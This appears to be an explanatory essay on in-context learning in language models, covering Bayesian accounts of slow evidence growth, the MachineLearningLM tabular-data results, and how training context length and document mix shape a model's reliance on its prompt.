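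The team tested the formula by asking Llama-3.1-8B whether it would make various statements. The prompts contained up to 128 earlier answers from a persona, such as someone who believes that life has no meaning. On held-out data, the formula's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's probabilities, averaged over five personas. In a further test, the model labeled the sentiment of sentences from financial news, with the three labels permuted. The correlation was 0.96, though the model needed many more demonstrations than for the personas.

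These correlations are impressive, but they test the growth of evidence less directly than they seem to. Bigelow and colleagues also changed the prior by adding steering vectors to the model's activations, and for the personas they held out steering strengths rather than prompt lengths. The 0.98 correlation therefore shows that the formula can fill in results for a held-out steering strength, but not that a formula fitted to short prompts can predict the results of long ones. They also fitted the formula to averages over many prompts, which can be much smoother than the model's response to any one prompt.

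### Is slow evidence still Bayesian?

For two fixed tasks and independent examples, Bayes' rule requires $\alpha$ to be zero. Bigelow and colleagues did not derive a positive value from a prior. They started from the observation that a language model's loss on successive demonstrations often falls as a power law, $A n^{-\alpha}$ above its final level. Adding up these losses over $N$ demonstrations gives approximately

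$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} A n^{-\alpha} \approx \frac{A}{1-\alpha}\,N^{1-\alpha}$$

They then discounted the evidence to match, so in this form the exponent is a correction to the Bayesian model, fitted to how language models behave.

A different prior could produce slow evidence without any correction. Suppose that under one hypothesis every answer matches the persona, while under the other, answers match it at some unknown rate, with all rates from 0 to 1 equally likely. The second hypothesis then gives $N$ matches in a row a probability of

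$$\int_0^1 q^N\,dq = \frac{1}{N+1}$$

Each match still favors the first hypothesis, but the log odds rise only as $\log(N+1)$. Starting from prior odds of 1 to 999, this Bayesian needs 998 matching answers to reach even odds. This growth is logarithmic, not a power law, but the example shows that slow growth alone doesn't refute Bayesian inference.

It does make the Bayesian explanation less like retrieval, because this learner has to estimate a rate, as does the Bayesian learner who expects a mixture of personas. But the discount may also arise simply because the network makes less use of each demonstration as the prompt gets longer. Fitting a curve to the model's outputs can't show which explanation is right.

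### Tables without column names

The strongest evidence against the idea that language models generally fit their demonstrations comes from tables of data. In *MachineLearningLM*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took classification problems from fields such as finance and biology, removed the column names and converted every measurement to a whole number from 0 to 999. Without the names, a model can't use prior knowledge of banks or diseases, so it has to infer the relationship between the numbers and the labels from the prompt.

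The team compared general-purpose models with one it had trained for this purpose and with two standard methods. Nearest neighbors copies labels from the most similar rows, and a random forest combines the votes of many decision trees. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Demonstrations | o3-mini | GPT-5-mini | Qwen2.5-7B | MachineLearningLM | Nearest neighbors | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
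| 8 | 57.0 | 57.8 | 51.8 | 58.4 | 55.3 | 59.1 |
| 64 | 59.6 | 60.4 | 57.2 | 70.0 | 65.9 | 71.4 |
| 512 | 58.8 | 62.5 | 60.1 | 75.3 | 71.1 | 77.7 |

When the number of demonstrations rose from 8 to 512, o3-mini gained 1.8 points and GPT-5-mini gained 4.7. A random forest gained 18.6 points from the same number of examples, so the demonstrations contained more information than the two models used. Both are small models from 2025, so their results don't establish what current models can do.

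Retrieval predicts an early plateau, but it isn't the whole explanation. Nearest neighbors gained 15.8 points, so the general-purpose models did not even copy effectively from similar rows. The similarity measure a model learns in pretraining works well for customer requests but may help little in judging whether two rows of unnamed numbers are alike.

The purpose-trained model, MachineLearningLM, started as the same Qwen2.5-7B in the table. Dong and colleagues trained it further on about three million synthetic tables, each with its own randomly generated causal structure and up to 1,024 demonstrations. In the first stage, it learned to imitate a random forest's predictions. After training, it gained 16.9 points between 8 and 512 demonstrations on real tables outside its training data, with no change to its weights during the test.

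Part of the model's lead could come from familiarity with the prompt format, which asked for dozens of answers at once. But its lead over GPT-5-mini grew from 0.6 points with 8 demonstrations to 12.8 points with 512, so format can't explain most of the difference. This is strong evidence of task learning, because no stored list could contain the relationships in those tables. It's less clear which algorithm the model used, since its accuracy was close to a random forest's, and random forests don't use gradient descent.

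### Reliance on context as a product of training

The two Qwen models in that comparison have the same architecture, but further training changed how much one of them gained from its demonstrations. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, from August 2026, suggests that ordinary training choices can also affect how heavily a model relies on its context. The researchers pretrained models with 20 million to 750 million weights on the same 10 billion tokens from long books, varying the context window from 512 to 32,768 tokens. On questions without supporting text, accuracy peaked at a window of around 2,048 tokens and declined at longer ones. The researchers propose that a model is less likely to store a fact in its weights if the training context usually supplies it.

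Another experiment controlled the content of the context more closely. The researchers finetuned Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion weights on exam questions, each preceded by eight documents, and varied how many of the documents were about the subject of the exam. Models trained with more documents on the subject were more accurate when the test documents supported the right answer, but less accurate with no documents and more easily misled by documents that supported a wrong answer.

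The researchers then trained only some parts of the smaller Qwen3 models. Training only the attention heads made the models rely more on the documents, while training only the feed-forward networks made them more accurate without documents. This fits the role of attention heads in moving information between positions.

The researchers also tested demonstrations rather than documents. They trained very small networks, with at most 7.5 million weights, on prompts with varying numbers of examples, then tested them with prompts whose examples followed either the true rule or a consistent false one, such as mapping "not 0" to 0. Longer training prompts made the networks increasingly sensitive to false examples in operations on bits and strings, but made no difference in arithmetic modulo 10. The networks came to depend more on the examples only in tasks where longer prompts also produced smaller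 training gradients, which the researchers take as a sign that the examples offered a simpler solution than storing the rule.

Even when the architecture is fixed, how far a network follows its prompt can depend on both the task and the training data. But a network can depend more on the examples without learning from them. With false examples, the networks' accuracy on bits and strings fell toward chance. A network that had fully adopted the false rule for "not" would have got nearly every "not" question wrong, so these networks may have stopped relying on the stored rule without reliably fitting the new one.
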